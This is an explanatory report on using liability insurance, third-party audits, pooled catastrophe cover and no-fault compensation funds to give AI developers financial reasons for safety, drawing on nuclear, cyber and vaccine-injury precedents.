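An auditor may gain from pleasing the company that pays it. But an insurer that must compensate the company's victims loses money if the audit misses a danger, so it has a reason to insist on a good audit.

In theory, insurers connect audits to liability when they set premiums. An AI company can't predict how much lawsuits from injured people will cost it, so it pays an insurer a fixed premium to cover them. The insurer needs to know how likely claims are before it sets the premium, so it asks for an audit. If the auditor confirms that the company has taken an effective precaution, the insurer expects to pay out less and charges less. At each renewal, the company therefore has a financial reason to be careful, even if it hasn't had an accident.

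### When a lower premium pays for an audit

The company from the earlier examples has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 billion of harm and could halve that chance for $2 million. If the law makes it insure the full $1 billion, and the insurer charges exactly what it expects to pay in claims, the premium is $10 million. The premium falls to $5 million if an auditor, who charges $1 million, verifies that the company has taken the precaution. Paying for the precaution and the audit would reduce the company's total spending from $10 million to $8 million, so it would pay for both.

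Insurance can connect audits to liability even for a company too poor to pay the damages itself, if it can afford the premium. But such a company wouldn't buy full cover voluntarily, because the cover mostly protects other people. A rich company that would always be held liable for the harm it caused would take precautions anyway, so compulsory insurance would only add the cost of the audit.

The premium has to fall by at least $3 million to cover the precaution and the audit, and small changes to the example can prevent that:

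| Situation | Premium without the precaution | Premium with it | Saving | Worth $3m? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full cover, precaution verified | $10m | $5m | $5m | Yes |
| Full cover, but the insurer can't tell who is careful | $10m | $10m | $0 | No |
| Cover limited to $100m | $1m | $0.5m | $0.5m | No |
| Full cover, but victims win only 30% of the time | $3m | $1.5m | $1.5m | No |

In this example, the policy limit would have to be at least $600 million. The last row matters most for chatbots. Liability insurers pay what courts award or the parties settle for, so if patients can't prove causation, the premium won't reflect their injuries either.

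### What insurers were selling in 2026

Many American insurers have so far prepared to exclude AI risks instead of pricing them. In July 2025 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy wording for the industry, published forms that exclude generative AI. The broadest form removes from a general liability policy any cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI, according to ISO's parent company (Jergler, 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*). If a chatbot's maker had that exclusion and no other cover, an injured patient could collect only from the company's own money.

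*The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports 4,078 state-level records of such exclusions by the end of July 2026, up from none in mid-2025, with 2,369 in force. The count comes from Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace that could gain business from worried contractors. It is based on filings with state regulators, which don't show how many customers' policies contain the wording. A lawyer interviewed by Jergler expected insurers to start using the exclusions soon, but thought their extent might not be clear until policies came up for renewal.

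The exclusions could affect companies that barely use AI. In an example from Rosanes, a builder who used AI for a single estimate might lose cover for a later claim on that project. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reports that John Doyle, the chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned of "real confusion and uncertainty" from broad exclusions. His colleague Nick Studer argued that AI would often be impossible to separate from the other causes of a loss. Marsh arranges cover for businesses, so it has an interest in opposing exclusions, but Studer is probably right that they would lead to disputes.

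Evan Greenberg, who runs the insurer Chubb, expects a mix of exclusions and separate AI policies, and can imagine certification standards helping insurers decide whom to cover (Hemenway 2026, *Chubb CEO Greenberg*). Some British insurers are already writing AI cover explicitly into their policies (Law360, *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*). CFC added AI cover to an intellectual property policy, which wouldn't normally pay for a patient's injuries (McGee 2026, *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage*).

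### AIUC-1, a standard written for insurance

The start-up Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) is trying to combine audits, certification and insurance. It launched in July 2025 with $15 million from investors and a standard for AI agents called AIUC-1. Its chief executive, Rune Kvist, told Goldman that agents passing the audit could get better insurance terms, much as cars with airbags do (*Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*, 2025).

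The AIUC-1 standard has 51 requirements, on matters such as human oversight and the safe handling of passwords and other secrets, according to Stan's *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance* (2026). It also requires testers to attack the agent every quarter. An insurer should learn more from this testing than from an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which doesn't require anyone to test the product. InsurTech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* reports that the voice company ElevenLabs was the first to get a policy backed by the standard.

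However, AIUC has several conflicts of interest. It writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance, as the cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. The company seeking a certificate chooses its auditor and decides which agent the audit covers. Zeltser compares this arrangement to that of the credit rating agencies, which took fees from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

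AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if certified agents caused harm. This answer is stronger if AIUC bears a large share of the losses than if the insurers behind it at Lloyd's of London bear most of them. It is also unclear whether a certificate includes insurance. Stan reports that customers who use a certified agent are insured through Lloyd's, while Zeltser describes the insurance as something AIUC sells and the certificate makes possible. A customer should ask to see the policy and its limit. The standard is too new to have a claims record that could show whether certified agents cause less harm.

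### Do insurers make their clients safer?

*Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), by the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue, is the best-known argument that insurers help prevent accidents. In a condensed version from the Cato Institute, they argue that insurers often have better information than government regulators and stronger reasons to use it. An insurer that finds a cheap way to prevent accidents can require its customers to adopt it, charge them less and win business from its rivals.

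Ben-Shahar and Logue's examples are mostly from older industries. Product liability insurers review designs, quality controls and warnings. Car insurers fund crash tests and have often given 20% discounts for a device that helps police find stolen cars. In workers' compensation, an employer's premium depends partly on its injury record, and Ben-Shahar and Logue cite some direct evidence that this pricing has made workplaces safer, especially at larger firms.

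Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz are much more sceptical in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022). Insurance can make people less careful because somebody else will pay, a problem called moral hazard. Inspections and discounts may undo only some of this damage. Abraham and Schwarcz argue that insurers should be called regulators only if their clients end up safer than they would be without insurance, and that many obstacles make this difficult.

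Much of the favourable evidence doesn't address that objection. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, describes a study which found that American drivers who accepted closer monitoring in return for a possible discount became 30% safer. But the study compares insured drivers under different arrangements, and the volunteers were already safer than average.

Evidence from oil and gas wells in Texas is more relevant, because the state began requiring financial guarantees from producers that might otherwise have gone bankrupt and left others to pay for damage. Judson Boomhower's *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019) found that environmental outcomes improved among small producers, partly because some of the worst left the business. The largest producers, which could already pay for damage, were mostly unaffected. This supports compulsory cover more for small AI companies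 than for large ones such as Google.

Cyber insurance is the closest comparison for AI insurance, and its record is mixed. After a surge in ransomware attacks around 2020, insurers raised premiums sharply, and many began to require basic protections such as a second login step. These requirements probably made some clients safer, but they came only after heavy losses. Research quoted by Trout found that new data and technology had made a "minimal" and "largely symbolic" difference to how insurers behaved.

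Cyber insurers can also save money by helping clients avoid liability, which is cheaper than preventing attacks. For instance, they can provide lawyers. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods found that these lawyers often discourage written reports on a breach. Insurers then have less information for pricing the next policy. Trout calls this kind of legal manoeuvring "the most severe failure mode for regulation by insurance". An AI insurer would have the same incentive, especially where liability depends on proving what the company knew.

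### Why the largest risks are hard to insure

Insurers normally set prices from past claims, but Marsh's chief executive said in October 2026 that there had been very few AI claims. If accidents are rare, claims will also accumulate slowly. Suppose an insurer covers ten companies for ten years. If each company has a 1% chance of an accident per year, there is a 37% chance that the insurer sees no accidents. If a precaution halves each company's risk to 0.5%, that rises to 61%. Ten years without an accident would therefore reveal little about whether the companies had taken the precaution, and their models would have changed many times by then.

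When insurers lack claims data, they can use other methods, such as physical models of hurricanes or inspections of nuclear plants. Audits could play a similar role for AI, but it is easier for auditors to verify that a safeguard exists than to estimate how much it reduces the chance of a disaster.

A second difficulty is that many businesses use the same few models. Imagine an insurer with 1,000 clients, each with a 1% chance of losing $10 million in a year. It expects to pay $100 million. If the losses are independent, it will very rarely pay more than twice that. But if every client depends on one model, and a faulty update would harm them all, the insurer faces a 1% chance of owing $10 billion. The expected loss is the same, but an insurer that collected $100 million in premiums would go bankrupt in a bad year unless it held much more capital.

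Policy limits are also too low to cover the largest losses. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, though one of its sources said the amount was much lower. Trout estimates that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of liability cover from commercial insurers, which is 2% of the cost of a $1 trillion catastrophe. Trout also finds that existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure.

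Trout nevertheless thinks that insurance could do the most good by preventing catastrophes that hurt people other than the company's customers. Bystanders, unlike customers, can't punish a company for selling a bad product, and founders may be too optimistic about rare disasters. The analysis suggests that insurers can do less to prevent routine product accidents, such as a user following bad advice from a chatbot. Trout works for AIUC, which did not fund the research, and the conclusion is awkward for AIUC's current business.

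Because the market won't provide catastrophic cover by itself, Trout recommends requiring a few major developers to buy it, ideally from a specialised mutual insurer they would own together. The law would stop a developer from insuring itself through a subsidiary it fully controlled. Each developer would then have money at stake in how carefully the others behaved.

### How nuclear insurance works

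American nuclear power already has something like this. Private insurers were unwilling to cover a reactor accident in full, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. It now provides about $16 billion for a single accident, in two layers. The operator of a large reactor must buy $500 million of private insurance. If that runs out, the operators of all such reactors must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, whoever caused the accident. The Act caps liability at the combined total, and Congress has promised to consider what to do about further losses.

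The scheme makes some money available quickly and reduces arguments over who should pay. In the most serious accidents, operators must give up most of their legal defences, so victims don't have to prove carelessness, but they must still prove that the accident caused their harm. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, but the courts dismissed the claims of about 2,000 people who could not show that radiation had made them ill.

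The effects on safety are mixed. The private insurers inspect plants and, as Trout notes, adjust premiums using an engineering rating, which rewards careful operators. Shared payments also give operators a reason to watch one another, and after Three Mile Island the operators set up an institute that inspects and rates plants. But in the second layer, a careless operator pays no more per reactor than a careful one. The cap also subsidizes operators, because they don't pay for harm above it. Nuclear safety also depends heavily on a public regulator that can shut a reactor down, so the industry's record doesn't show what insurance could achieve alone.

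The arrangement would be harder to copy for AI. The United States has more than 90 reactors to share the cost, but only about five frontier developers. To raise $16 billion, each developer would have to contribute more than $3 billion. The developers also compete fiercely and might not want a rival's engineers helping to judge their safeguards.

Governments could provide cover above what private insurers can offer, as several do for terrorism. The American terrorism programme charges insurers nothing in advance, while Britain's Pool Re collects premiums from them and pays the Treasury for a guarantee. The R Street Institute (2016) asked whether a public backstop for cyberattacks would displace private insurers or create moral hazard. A free guarantee seems more likely to do both than one insurers pay for. Trout suggests charging AI developers a premium based on their risk, which would work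 like a tax on dangerous conduct. Officials would have to estimate the chance of an unprecedented disaster, but a premium based on a rough estimate would probably be better than free cover.

### Compensation without proof of fault

For ordinary injuries, legislators could instead create a fund that pays victims whether or not the company was careless. The American vaccine injury programme has paid more than $5 billion since 1988. The money comes from a tax on each dose of 75 cents for every disease the vaccine prevents. An official table lists recognised injuries and how soon after vaccination each must appear. If a claimant's injury fits the table, the programme presumes that the vaccine caused it.

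Such a table would be difficult to write for chatbots. A fund could spare Scott Winters from proving that OpenAI was careless, but someone would still have to decide whether he stayed in his recliner because of ChatGPT. With generous rules on causation, the fund would pay for many injuries that would have happened anyway, while strict rules would leave claimants with the main problem they face in lawsuits, which is proving causation.

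A flat levy also gives companies little reason to improve safety. Suppose two chatbot companies each pay $5 million a year into a fund, and one spends $2 million to halve the injuries it causes. Its levy stays at $5 million, so it ends up $2 million worse off than its rival. Workers' compensation shows that a system can pay victims without proof of fault and still charge dangerous firms more. A fund for AI injuries should do the same, using audits to set levies where there are too few claims to price the risk fairly. It should also recover its payments from companies that were reckless. The fund should be able to demand companies' internal records, since victims who accept compensation without suing would no longer bring that evidence out in court.
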